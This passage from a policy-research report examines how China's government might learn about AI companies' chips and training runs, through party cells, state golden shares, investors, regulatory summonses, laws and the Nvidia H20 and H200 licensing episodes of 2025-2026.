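Johnson makes the boldest case for influence. He describes party organisations throughout large and technologically advanced companies, working like a second system of governance beside the board. Members swear to carry out the Party's decisions, keep its secrets and put its interests first, and Johnson argues that these duties can override their duties to their employer. An engineer who is a Party member would then have a reason to tell the Party about a training run despite a confidentiality agreement, and not to tell the employer about the disclosure.

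von Carnap gives party cells a broad set of tasks: making sure the firm follows regulations, teaching ideology and policing loyalty. In some cases, he writes, they also open the way to state capital or help to steer executives' decisions. The Berlin institute MERICS takes a similar view in a podcast episode, MERICS's *The party and the private economy*, which describes the Party as increasing its control by guiding capital, controlling shares and taking part in corporate governance. The Swedish defence research agency FOI looks at ownership, party organisations and political signalling together. FOI's *The Chinese Communist Party’s influence over businesses* (2025) concludes that rules first written for state-owned firms have increasingly come to affect private ones as well.

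The evidence that party organisations themselves produce this influence is weaker. Johnson concedes that evidence on how firms carry out the relevant policies is fragmentary. He argues that because party rules oblige these organisations to serve the Party's goals, and technology companies often do serve those goals, the organisations are probably doing what the rules require. But companies might instead serve those goals because they fear regulators or want government contracts.

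One of Johnson's own examples shows the difficulty of attributing a firm's compliance to its party committee. Over four months in 2021, Tencent pledged 100 billion yuan to causes that the leadership favoured, more than its profit for the first half of the year. It announced the second half of the money a day after Xi gave a speech on sharing wealth, and shortly after a newspaper under the state news agency called online games "spiritual opium". The pledges are strong evidence that Tencent does what Beijing wants, but its managers could have worked out what to do by reading the news, and Johnson does not describe the party committee as playing any part.

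Hawes, by contrast, argues that owners have taken control of the party branches in their firms. Management appoints and pays the people who run the branch, and chief executives often become its secretary to prevent a rival centre of power. Hawes cites a 2010 national survey in which almost 70% of entrepreneurs who were Party members were also party secretary of their own firm. Another survey found that only 0.4% of entrepreneurs considered the branch essential to their business. Branches met once every three to six months on average, and 15% of firms held no regular meetings.

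Even an active branch may have little to do with politics. Hawes finds that management at Huawei, which designs many of China's AI chips, has turned the party organisation into a training centre that motivates staff. According to von Carnap, Huawei also supplies "Smart Party Building" systems that the Party uses to manage and train its cadres digitally. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can run its own branch for business purposes and still sell software to the Party.

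Much of the research behind the argument that party organisations are symbolic is old. The academic studies Hawes cites date from 2008 to 2017, before the code for listed companies and the appeal to private firms in 2019. They also describe private firms in general, most of which hold no information that Beijing urgently wants. The argument that party organisations have influence draws on newer material about larger companies, but much of it consists of party documents, which record what the Party wants its organisations to do.

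The two sides agree on some facts but interpret them differently. Hawes argues that an owner who serves as party secretary has taken over the branch. Ma also finds that the secretary is usually a senior manager, but believes that such managers are less free to put business first than they were before Xi. Settling this would require evidence of what secretaries do when the Party's interests conflict with the firm's, not just of who holds the post, and such conflicts seldom become public.

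Hawes probably has the stronger argument about ordinary private firms, where the party branch seems to be small, quiet and controlled by the owner. The argument is weaker for Alibaba or ByteDance, because officials watch them closely and their party organisations are large enough to have specialised staff. But even a well-staffed organisation may not send the Party useful reports on computing clusters, particularly if the owner controls it.

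### Comparing firms with and without a party organisation

Researchers cannot tell whether party organisations make firms more transparent just by comparing tax payments, published accounts or pollution reports at firms that have one and firms that do not, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Firms with a party organisation tend to be larger, and they are more often manufacturers or publishers of online content. If they also reported more fully to the state, the reason might be that large firms employ more accountants, or that officials inspect them more often.

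Lin and Milhaupt largely avoid this problem because they study which firms adopt party clauses, rather than the effects of those clauses. They control for size, age, debt, profitability, province and other firm characteristics. The private firms that adopted the clauses already had closer ties to the state, so officials may have known more about them from the start. Any study of the clauses' effects would have to account for this difference.

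Lin and Milhaupt's later study, *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (2023), bears more directly on what the state knows. The system gathers data on companies and rates how trustworthy they are. Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, was the only local government to publish its scores. The study found that politically connected firms in Zhejiang scored higher, although the system is supposed to measure whether firms obey the law.

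To check whether connected firms score higher because they behave better, the researchers looked at which part of the score produced the advantage. It came from the "social responsibility" category, which gives credit for government awards and contributions linked to the Party. An official who relied on the total score would therefore partly be measuring how well a firm displays loyalty. The study concerns political connections rather than party organisations, but it shows how signals of loyalty can end up in data that the state collects for another purpose. A firm with a model party branch might likewise seem open and reliable to officials who had never seen its data centre.

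Researchers could test whether a party branch improves a firm's reporting by comparing firms with two Party members to firms with three, the number that makes a branch. These firms should be much alike in other respects, so a jump in the quality of reporting between two and three would probably come from the branch. But most of them would be very small, and loose enforcement of the rule would weaken the comparison. Researchers could also compare the 38 older internet firms that set up their first party organisation in 2013 or later before and after they did so. But the CAC took over the regulation of online content in 2014, and oversight of internet firms became stricter in general, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a new party branch from that of stricter regulation.

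### Information flowing upward

These studies measure whether a party organisation exists, when the firm set it up, what the charter promises, who serves as secretary, how often the branch meets and what entrepreneurs think of it, all of which researchers can learn from public documents or surveys. None of them measures whether any party or government body knew what equipment a firm had or what research it planned. A party secretary's reports to the local party committee are internal, and an outsider would need access to them and to the firm's own records to check what the committee had learned.

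Ma's claim that the Party can follow firms' investment plans through party organisations is the most relevant here. The study's data are not enough to test it, because they record only whether a firm has a party organisation and when it was set up.

The studies' measurements are mostly relevant to the first of the four steps from firm to ministry, which is that someone in the channel has the information. The high share of large firms with party organisations and the practice of recommending party members for technical posts both suggest that someone in a big AI company's party organisation knows about its computing clusters.

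The findings are less encouraging for Beijing on the second step, passing the information on. By 2018, few listed private firms had given their party committee a formal right to hear about major decisions, and hardly any had promised a full-time deputy who could follow the business every day. A branch that meets every three to six months could easily miss a 90-day training run, and would almost certainly miss a nine-day one. The branches of a large AI company may well meet more often, though, and members who work together can also talk outside meetings.

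Almost no published findings cover the last two steps, which are understanding the information and getting it to a body that can act. Digital party-building could make the last step easier, since reports entered in a shared system can reach a higher office without anyone forwarding them. The platforms that von Carnap describes probably hold records of people and courses. If they also listed members' jobs, an official could use them to find the Party members who run a company's computing clusters and ask them how many chips the clusters contain.

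## State shareholdings and the directors they appoint

An official with a seat on a company's board has a formal claim to information, unlike the party organisation in most private firms. Chinese state investors have obtained such seats at several large internet groups, usually by buying 1% of a subsidiary. Journalists call these stakes golden shares, and the official term is "special management shares". Their main purpose is to control what the companies publish. How much officials learn about chips through them depends largely on which subsidiary the state has bought into.

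### From the 2013 reform agenda to the 2016 advice

Special management shares began as a way for the state to own less. In November 2013 the Party's Central Committee adopted reforms that included an experiment with these shares in "important state-owned media enterprises" that the government had turned into companies, according to the official English text, China Daily's *Decision of the CCCPC on Some Major Issues* (2015). Wei (2023), in *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies*, a Wall Street Journal article, cites officials and advisers who took part in the discussions and said the state was meant to sell its majority holdings in media and other firms to private investors while keeping some control.

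Within three years, regulators were using the idea in reverse, to bring the state into private companies. On 18 May 2016 the media regulator urged the big video platforms, including Youku Tudou and Tencent's, to sign initial agreements with state media groups by 10 June. According to Global Voices' *China Mandates State-Private Management Model to Censor the Internet* (2016), the platforms would sell between 1% and 10% of their shares, and the buyer would check programmes before release and have a say in investments, partnerships and senior appointments. The agreements were voluntary in form, despite the word "Mandates" in that title, and *China mulls new ways to control video websites* (2016) likewise reported only that the authorities might encourage state firms to take stakes.

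The regulator also advised the state buyers to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a January 2023 Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. These terms would suit censorship. They do not cover equipment or research, although a board seat can give the buyers information on both.

Sayari, a company that sells corporate data, reports in its brief *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) that the CAC ordered all online news services in May 2017 to adopt special management shares. Firms that needed a licence could hardly refuse. In *Myth vs. Fact*, a leaflet for American lawmakers, TikTok attributes the state's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary to the media licences that Chinese law requires for news and information products.

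### ByteDance and Wu Shugang

In late April 2021 Beijing ByteDance Technology, the group's main company in mainland China, sold 1% of its shares to a state investor called WangTouZhongWen. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* traces the buyer to the China Internet Investment Fund, which gets its money from state-owned banks and companies and operates under the CAC and the Ministry of Finance. The Irish Times reports that two other state groups took part in the purchase.

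Together they paid 2 million yuan, which is 1% of the company's registered capital of 200 million yuan and a trivial sum for a share in one of the world's largest internet businesses. A buyer on such terms does not need to work out what the company's assets are worth, so the state probably learned little about them from the purchase.

The buyer could nominate one of three directors and chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. (The South China Morning Post names three directors besides Wu, so the board may have been larger at first.) Under the company's charter, Wu had a say over its "business strategy and investment plans", mergers, the use of profits, and the choice and pay of its three top executives. The other directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters, but not on content. The company needed Wu's approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief,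 who acts as chief censor, and Wu could chair its content safety committee or choose the person who did. The board had to meet at least once a quarter and whenever Wu proposed a meeting.

If this company's board had to approve a large computing cluster, Wu would have seen the proposal, probably before the company spent the money. But a proposal to buy chips does not list the training runs that engineers will later schedule on them, and a whole run could start and finish between two board meetings, just as it could between party branch meetings.

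Wu may also not have known what to ask. Most of Wu's public career was in propaganda. The South China Morning Post names three fellow directors, who were the chairman, the editor-in-chief and the head of human resources. The board apparently had no engineer. According to Sayari, the editor-in-chief, Zhang Fuping, was also secretary of ByteDance's party committee, so the party organisation and the state shareholding were both represented on the board.

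This had changed somewhat by March 2023, when, according to Wei, the state's director was an official from the CAC bureau that oversees data security and algorithms. Such an official would be much more likely than Wu to understand what 50,000 chips are for. Wei also reports that the leadership wanted the stake partly to have a say in what happened to TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Wei's account is the best evidence that a golden share can serve purposes other than censorship.

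### Alibaba, Tencent and Kuaishou

State investors bought into Alibaba through its media businesses. On 4 January 2023, a vehicle of the same CAC-linked fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, and the company appointed a director called Zhou Mo, which is also the name of a mid-level CAC official. People involved told the Financial Times that the aim was tighter control over content at Youku, a video service, and UCWeb, a browser. AsiaFundManagers' *China takes ‘golden shares’ in Alibaba; Tencent next* reports that the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of Youku's film and television company and put one of its own executives, Jin Jun, on the board. Alibaba has developed its Qwen models mainly in its cloud business, a different part of the group.

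At Tencent, the stake was still under discussion in January 2023. The company was pushing for a buyer from its home city of Shenzhen, according to a person close to it, and executives at the video site Bilibili similarly hoped for one from Shanghai. But on 18 October 2023 a vehicle of the Beijing-based fund paid 600,000 yuan for 1% of Shenzhen Yayue Technology, an information technology and internet services company that a Tencent subsidiary had owned outright. Ye does not mention a new director in *Beijing takes ‘golden share’ in a Tencent subsidiary, records show*, a Reuters report on the deal.

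| Company in which the state holds 1% | State investor | Date | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing ByteDance Technology (since renamed Beijing Douyin Information Service) | China Internet Investment Fund and two state groups | April 2021 | Wu Shugang, later another CAC official |
| Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 2022 | Shi Yesen |
| Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba) | China Internet Investment Fund | January 2023 | Zhou Mo |
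| Youku Film and Television (Alibaba) | Zhejiang Media Group | by early 2023 | Jin Jun |
| Shenzhen Yayue (Tencent) | China Internet Investment Fund | October 2023 | none reported |

The state may hold more such stakes than these. ByteDance agreed to its golden share in late 2019, according to Ye, about a year and a half before the stake appeared in the company register. Sayari says the register does not label golden shares, so analysts must infer them from clues such as a 1% holding and a new director with a career in government.

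Reporters disagree about what state shareholders learn. Ye writes that the stakes let the government access online data and monitor the companies' business activities. Bloomberg's *China's government to take golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent* says it is unclear how Beijing would ever use its holding, and presents access to important data as analysts' speculation. Neither report gives an example of a state director obtaining specific information.

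### What the law lets a shareholder and a director see

The revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, gives even a 1% shareholder considerable rights on paper. Any shareholder of a limited liability company, the usual form for the subsidiaries in the table, may inspect and copy:

- the charter and the register of shareholders;
- minutes of shareholders' meetings and resolutions of the board;
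- financial reports.

A shareholder may also ask to inspect the account books and the vouchers behind them, such as invoices and receipts, and may send an accounting or law firm to do it. The 2023 revision added the right to see vouchers.

An accountant with a few days and some technical help could use a company's vouchers to estimate how many chips it controls. An invoice for servers normally gives the model, number and price, and a company that rents computing power pays a monthly bill. The next training run would be harder to find, because a run on chips the company already owns may not produce an invoice.

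The company can refuse to open its books and vouchers if it has reasonable grounds to think the shareholder has an improper purpose that could harm it. It has 15 days to answer, and the shareholder can then go to court. A training run on 100,000 chips could start and finish in that time. In a joint-stock company, the form a firm must take before listing in mainland China, only shareholders who have held at least 3% for 180 consecutive days may ask for books and vouchers. The charter can set a lower threshold, but without one a 1% golden share would not be enough.

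Directors depend more on what the company shows them. The law lets the board decide business and investment plans, so a director should see any major purchase submitted for its approval. It gives individual directors no general right to inspect the company's records, although a charter can grant one. It also forbids directors to disclose the company's secrets without authorisation, so an official who sat on a board and told the CAC about an unannounced training run would arguably break the law. Few companies would sue, but managers who expect a director to pass on information can leave the details out of the board papers.

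### Which company in the group has the chips

A shareholder's right to inspect extends to the company's wholly owned subsidiaries, but not to its partly owned subsidiaries, its parent, or sister companies under the same parent. How much the state can learn from a golden share in a large group therefore depends on where in the group the company sits.

*ByteDance releases first public update to corporate structure since 2020* (Oreskovic, 2023) describes a chart of the company's structure that ByteDance published in March 2023. ByteDance Ltd., registered in the Cayman Islands, is at the top and has seven subsidiaries, including TikTok Ltd. and the Hong Kong-based Douyin Group. The Beijing company with the 1% state stake appears under the Douyin Group, and contracts rather than shares connect it to the Cayman parent. Many Chinese internet groups use this arrangement because China restricts foreign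 ownership of media businesses. Chinese shareholders own the company that holds the licences, and contracts pass control and profits to the parent abroad.

The state's inspection rights start at the Beijing company and run down to whatever it wholly owns. They do not run up to the Cayman Islands or across to TikTok. The chart does not show which company buys the group's chips, rents its cloud capacity or employs its AI researchers, and the value of the golden share depends on the answer:

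- If the Beijing company or a wholly owned subsidiary does these things, the state shareholder could ask for the invoices and the payroll.
- If a sister company in China does them, the Beijing company might pay it for computing services, and the shareholder would see the bill but not the cluster.
- If a subsidiary abroad rents the chips, the Beijing company's records may contain nothing about them.

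The Beijing company may do more than hold licences. A ByteDance spokesperson told Oreskovic that it was the name of the group's China business. A Congressional Research Service analysis, as summarised by Legis1, describes it as holding licences to some of ByteDance's core Chinese technology. But ByteDance told the Financial Times that the unit had "no ownership, visibility or input into" its global operations. ByteDance had an obvious interest in saying so while American politicians were threatening to ban TikTok, but the structure supports the statement as far as formal rights go. Since ByteDance has trained models in data centres abroad, the state's director may have the least formal access to some of its largest training runs.

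The state holds shares in two media companies at Alibaba. Unless one of them owns the cloud business, which is very unlikely, their board papers and invoices would show little beyond their own spending on computing. The same may be true of Tencent, but Shenzhen Yayue's business is described too vaguely to be sure.

These limits apply only to formal rights. Wu's successor could still ask ByteDance's chief executive about the whole group's chips and would probably get an answer. The CAC could ask the same question as a regulator without owning the 1%, but the golden share adds a person with a reason to be at the company every quarter.

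Sayari warns that the government could extend the golden-share system beyond media. Beijing would learn far more than it does from its existing stakes if it held a golden share in the company that runs a group's data centres and that company's charter required the state director's approval for clusters above a certain size. The government could do this without a new law by taking stakes in other subsidiaries.

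### State investors in the AI laboratories

State funds have also put much larger sums into companies whose main business is AI. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu. Private groups such as Alibaba and Tencent have been more prominent among the backers of Moonshot and MiniMax. The state funds' investments are ordinary ones made at a negotiated price, without the special rights over content. But they are usually in the company that trains the models, or in its parent, which largely removes the problem of holding shares in the wrong subsidiary.

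DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026, when it began raising money to pay for computing capacity. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), citing the company register, reports that the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which took part in the first round, owns about 0.28% of DeepSeek's operating company. Most of the other new investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, share a separate vehicle that holds 8.52%.

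According to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, investors other than the national fund have no votes, cannot sell for five years and do not expect board seats. The national fund invested 1 billion yuan directly, can vote and can sell when it likes. The report does not mention a board seat for the fund.

The fund's 0.28% stake in DeepSeek is much smaller than a golden share, but the fund paid close to the price another investor did. It spent 1 billion yuan, which values DeepSeek at about 357 billion yuan. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) derives a valuation of 351 billion yuan from the other investor's purchase. By contrast, the 1% stake in ByteDance cost 2 million yuan. Spending 1 billion yuan gives the fund a reason to examine the company it is buying into.

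Because the fund directly holds a stake in DeepSeek's operating company, which is a limited liability company, it can ask to see the company's books and vouchers however small the stake. Tencent and CATL invested through a partnership, so any such right belongs to the partnership. The fund may soon lose this advantage because DeepSeek has begun preparing to list in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne, and would first have to become a joint-stock company, where the 3% threshold applies.

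The second round, in the autumn of 2026, brought in state-owned companies. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists China Mobile, China Telecom and an entity under Citic Securities among the members of a new investment vehicle that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile contributed about 7.7% of the vehicle's money, or roughly 8 billion yuan, for an indirect stake of 1.3%. If the terms resemble those of the first round, it has no vote. But China Mobile and China Telecom also run data centres and sell cloud services. If DeepSeek rents capacity from them, they will know from their own machines how many chips it uses, much sooner than any shareholder would.

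### What investors learn

Before investing, a fund normally carries out due diligence, in which it examines the company's contracts, accounts, staff and plans. If an AI developer is raising money to pay for computing capacity, the fund would naturally ask how many chips it has, how many it wants to buy, from whom, and when. The answers cover much of what an official would need to know, including the timing of the next large model.

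DeepSeek's investors could at least see the scale of its ambitions. According to earlier reports cited by Yicai Global, it sought 50 billion yuan in the second round and raised about 105.5 billion. If an advanced chip costs 300,000 yuan, including its share of the server and network, 100,000 chips cost 30 billion yuan. DeepSeek could therefore pay for a leading cluster several times over, if it could get the chips. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors that the company's goal remained artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

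How much more they learned is uncertain. A founder who can persuade Tencent to invest without voting rights can probably also refuse to give investors a list of suppliers. Demand for the second round was so strong that the company doubled its target, and investors who are competing to take part do not usually press for sensitive information. The national fund was in a stronger position than the others, as its voting rights suggest, and may have asked for more information.

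After investing, an investor gets information mainly from board papers and periodic reports. Without a board seat, it would depend on the information the investment agreement requires the company to provide, often annual accounts and quarterly figures. These would show spending on computing some months late, but not normally how the company had divided its chips between training and answering users' questions.

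A company that lists its shares must disclose its finances publicly. According to Zhipu's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in January 2026, the company spent a little over 1.1 billion yuan on computing services for research and development in the first half of 2025, around 70% of its research and development budget. An official can convert this into a rough number of chips. At an assumed 15 yuan per hour for an advanced chip, 1.1 billion yuan buys about 73 million chip-hours, or some 17,000 chips running day and night for six months. At half that price, the estimate would be 34,000 chips.

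The estimate does not measure the largest single run, because Zhipu could have used the same chip-hours for one run on most of its chips or for hundreds of small experiments. The figures were also about half a year old when the prospectus appeared, long enough to plan and release a new model. The total covers only Zhipu's research spending, so a full count of its computing power would also include the chips that serve its customers.

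Private companies do not have to publish even this much. AsiaOne notes that DeepSeek has no routine disclosure duties and never announced its first funding round. The price became public because Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker that must report its investments, had put 40 million yuan into a fund that bought a small stake. Korrun's filing gave the size and price of the stake but no information about chips. If DeepSeek applies to list in Shanghai, the stock exchange will send it written questions and normally publish the answers. If the exchange asked about computing suppliers, Beijing could learn more from the answer than from all the golden shares in the table, and Washington would learn it at the same time.

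### From the fund to the ministry

The state investors that hold golden shares report to different parts of the government. The China Internet Investment Fund reports to the CAC, a central body, while Zhejiang Media Group and Beijing's television station report to provincial and city propaganda systems, respectively. Tencent's and Bilibili's efforts to get a buyer from their home cities suggest that companies would rather deal with officials they know.

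A city fund would naturally report to the city's finance or state-assets office, which wants to know whether the investment is safe and whether the laboratory has kept any promise to hire or build locally. The office may well also learn about a planned data centre, particularly one in the city. But a fund's accounts record what its stake in a laboratory is worth. An official in Beijing who read them would learn that Hangzhou owned part of Zhipu, but not how many chips Zhipu had. The fund's managers have usually also signed a confidentiality agreement, and the city has its own reasons not to volunteer what else it knows.

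DeepSeek's state investors give Beijing a more direct way to learn about the company. The National AI Industry Investment Fund gets nearly all its money from the third national semiconductor fund, whose largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance. China Mobile and China Telecom belong to the central government, and MIIT regulates them. None of the state investors that Yicai Global names is a Hangzhou city fund. If the national fund's managers recorded DeepSeek's chip numbers during due diligence, a central state body already has them. A planning official would still have to know that the record existed and persuade the fund to share it. The numbers would also date from the spring of 2026, before DeepSeek had raised most of the money it now has to spend.

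## Summonses, meetings and requests for approval

Officials can also call a meeting with a firm and ask how many chips it has. This is the most direct of the informal channels, because the answer goes to the agency that called the meeting without passing through a district party office or an investment fund. Chinese officials used it repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, first to question AI firms about Nvidia chips and later to discuss the firms' unreleased models. They also began to require approval for certain chip imports, investments and foreign trips, and each application gives them some information about the applicant.

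### How a summons works

When a regulator summons a firm, it calls the firm's representatives to a meeting to question, warn or instruct them. The Chinese word, *yuetan*, means roughly "an arranged talk", and lawyers writing in English often call it an administrative interview. ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, places the practice between administrative guidance and administrative investigation. A summons has no direct legal effect, so a firm that changes nothing afterwards has not broken an order, but stronger enforcement often follows.

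Regulators publicise some summonses. In early 2026 Beijing's city market regulator called in 12 platforms that sell train tickets, including Ctrip, Meituan and Didi, according to TechNode's *China tightens oversight of online ticket platforms* (2026). The regulator told them to stop suggesting that customers could pay for priority and to display their prices clearly. It probably learned little at the meeting, since anyone could see the claims on the platforms.

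Officials did not announce the meetings on chips, and most of what is public about them comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Some of these people presumably work for the companies, which benefit if the public and the government believe the companies badly need chips. The reports largely agree on who met whom but differ more on what officials ordered.

A firm usually has some warning of a summons and can decide what to say. The person who attends may be a senior executive or someone from the government-relations department, who would have to get any figure on chips from the engineers who run the clusters. A representative who has prepared for a meeting with the CAC probably would not let slip an awkward number the way an engineer chatting at a party branch meeting might.

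How much is put in writing varies. CAC rules from 2015 on summonses to online news services require regulators to send at least two officers, give the reason in advance and keep a record, but they do not cover a discussion of chip purchases with a cloud company. In the chip episodes, some firms received written notices and others were told what to do at a meeting. In one case officials compiled the firms' answers, so at least one agency should have them on file.

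Officials often use such meetings for window guidance, which means giving instructions orally or privately, without a published rule. The term comes from central banking, where the Bank of Japan used to tell commercial banks how much to lend. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to withdraw. It mainly carries information from the government to the firm, so an official who tells a firm to stop buying a chip does not learn how many the firm already has.

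An instruction that allows exceptions can give officials information about the firms that request them. In late April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital in coming funding rounds unless they got clearance first, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. A firm that wants clearance has to name the investor and the amount, and officials can easily ask what the money is for. An AI laboratory would probably say computing power. The NDRC could then estimate how many chips the firm hoped to buy, but only for firms that sought American money.

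### The law behind a question

Writers who argue that Chinese firms cannot keep secrets from the state usually cite three laws. The legislature amended the oldest of them, the Cybersecurity Law, in October 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, is an English translation of the amended text. The most relevant articles are these:

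- **Cybersecurity Law.** Article 51 (Article 49 before the amendment) requires network operators to cooperate with lawful inspections by the CAC and other departments. Article 58 (formerly 56) lets departments at provincial level or above summon a firm's legal representative or main person in charge over a serious security risk or an incident.
- **Data Security Law.** Article 35 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through a strict approval procedure.
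- **National Intelligence Law.** Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help, and under Article 16 their officers may, with approval, question people and consult files.

On paper, these powers extend to a firm's chips. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which would include a list of servers or a training schedule. A computing cluster also fits the Cybersecurity Law's broad definition of a network. But the police and the intelligence agencies hold the widest powers. The CAC's powers under these laws concern security, which may help explain why it raised information risks when it questioned firms about chip purchases. The three laws give the NDRC little power, though it could make good use of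 figures on planned clusters.

A fourth rule, Article 19 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, comes closer to training. It requires firms that offer such services to the public to cooperate with inspections and, on request, explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. An official who knew the amount of training data and the size of the model could roughly estimate how many operations the training run took. But the article does not mention chips, and the measures do not apply to a model that a firm keeps for its own use.

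The fines for refusing are small. Under Article 48 of the Data Security Law, a firm that does not cooperate with the collection of data faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Even the maximum would probably not pay for two advanced chips. Losing the goodwill of the regulators who approve its models, chip imports and share listings would hurt a large firm much more. An unfriendly regulator can also impose much larger fines, as Alibaba's 2021 fine for monopolistic practices shows.

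The laws therefore make it hard for a firm to refuse outright, but they do much less to ensure that its answer is accurate. If the CAC informally asked how many chips a firm expected to need and the firm gave a high estimate, it is hard to say which article the firm would have broken. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law also creates a duty to help rather than to report, so until an agency asks, a firm can comply with it fully without telling anyone about its next training run.

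### The H20 meetings of 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in late 2023. Washington effectively banned the chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. The CAC then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors" that could expose Chinese users' data. Soon afterwards, the CAC, MIIT and other agencies approached the chip's buyers.

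Officials called in Tencent and ByteDance and asked why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy from Chinese suppliers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters report from August 2025. They also met Baidu and some smaller firms. One source said officials were also worried that the material Nvidia had requested from customers, to submit to the American government for review, could include sensitive information such as client data.

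News organisations disagreed about what officials had ordered. Reuters' sources said the firms did not have to stop buying. Bloomberg reported written notices that discouraged the use of the H20, especially for work connected with the government or national security. The Information, an American technology news site, reported that at a meeting with more than a dozen firms, the CAC had told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to suspend purchases altogether. Kumar reports all three versions in *Nvidia's H20 chips under fire in China*. They may all be partly true, because agencies can tell different firms different things, and an executive may reasonably take strong discouragement from the CAC as an order.

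The officials could already tell from public information that the firms were buying H20s. Nvidia reported $17 billion of sales in China for the financial year that ended in January 2025, and the American decision to allow the chip again was front-page news. At the meetings, the officials could learn why each firm preferred Nvidia. An honest answer would have touched on the third of the five facts, what the firm uses its chips for. A firm might say, for example, that its training software was written for Nvidia's chips and would take months to move to others. Officials would learn a good deal from this about how much the firm depended on Nvidia, but nothing about the date of its next training run.

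### The H200, from estimates to licences

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. One H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent because the two chips have about the same arithmetic speed, although the H200 has more memory. Within days, Chinese officials held what The Information called emergency meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. They asked the companies to assess their demand for the chip, said they would compile the responses, and promised a decision soon.

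In January 2026 officials asked some firms to hold back their orders for Nvidia's H200 chips while the government decided what to do. Later that month they gave several firms approval in principle, but few chips followed. In May Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the company had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China and was unsure whether Beijing would allow any imports.

In the summer, officials told firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, but that each would have to say how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The government had not settled on a total, which might come to less than 200,000 chips. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, adds that this total was less than half of what the firms had requested.

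Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming at self-sufficiency. If they are right, the leadership knew that its AI firms were short of computing power for training. The firms had good reason to make sure the leadership knew about the shortage.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China started slowly. In mid-July an American commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). With 10,000 chips, a company could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

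The United States had cleared these firms to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Regulators said that firms could ship them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the chips that did enter the mainland came in under individual licences. A firm that used its full American allowance and brought in only 10,000 chips would have 90,000 elsewhere, nearly enough for a leading training run according to the CSIS figure. Mainland energy reviews are one of the government's better registers of computing power, but they do not cover data centres in Hong Kong or abroad. The government's effort to help Chinese chipmakers may therefore move a good part of its firms' new computing power outside the scope of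 these reviews.

More figures came out in November 2026, from the American side. *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), the Russian trade site ServerNews's summary of a Bloomberg report, reports that by May Washington had approved the sale of 272,000 advanced chips to Chinese customers, including Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. For these chips, the American licence files may well have been as good a record of Chinese firms' intended purchases as anything in Beijing. However, the files record approvals, and most of the H200s had not been delivered by the summer.

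### What the chip questions revealed

| Episode | What firms had to tell officials | Which of the five facts it touches |
|---|---|---|
| H20 meetings, August 2025 | Why they bought Nvidia chips rather than Chinese ones | What the chips are for, in general terms |
| H200 meetings, December 2025 | How many they would want | The number of chips, but only future ones of one type |
| H200 requests, by July 2026 | How many they need, and why | The same, plus intended use and perhaps the next training run |
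| H200 import licences, by August 2026 | How many they are bringing in | The number of these chips, and whether they are in the mainland |

The July requirement to give a reason is the most informative item, because a firm that wants 50,000 chips for training would describe the model it hopes to train. Officials could have learned roughly how large the run would be and in which quarter it would start if they pressed for details, but almost nothing if they accepted an answer like "to meet growing demand for AI services". Whether they pressed is unclear from the published accounts.

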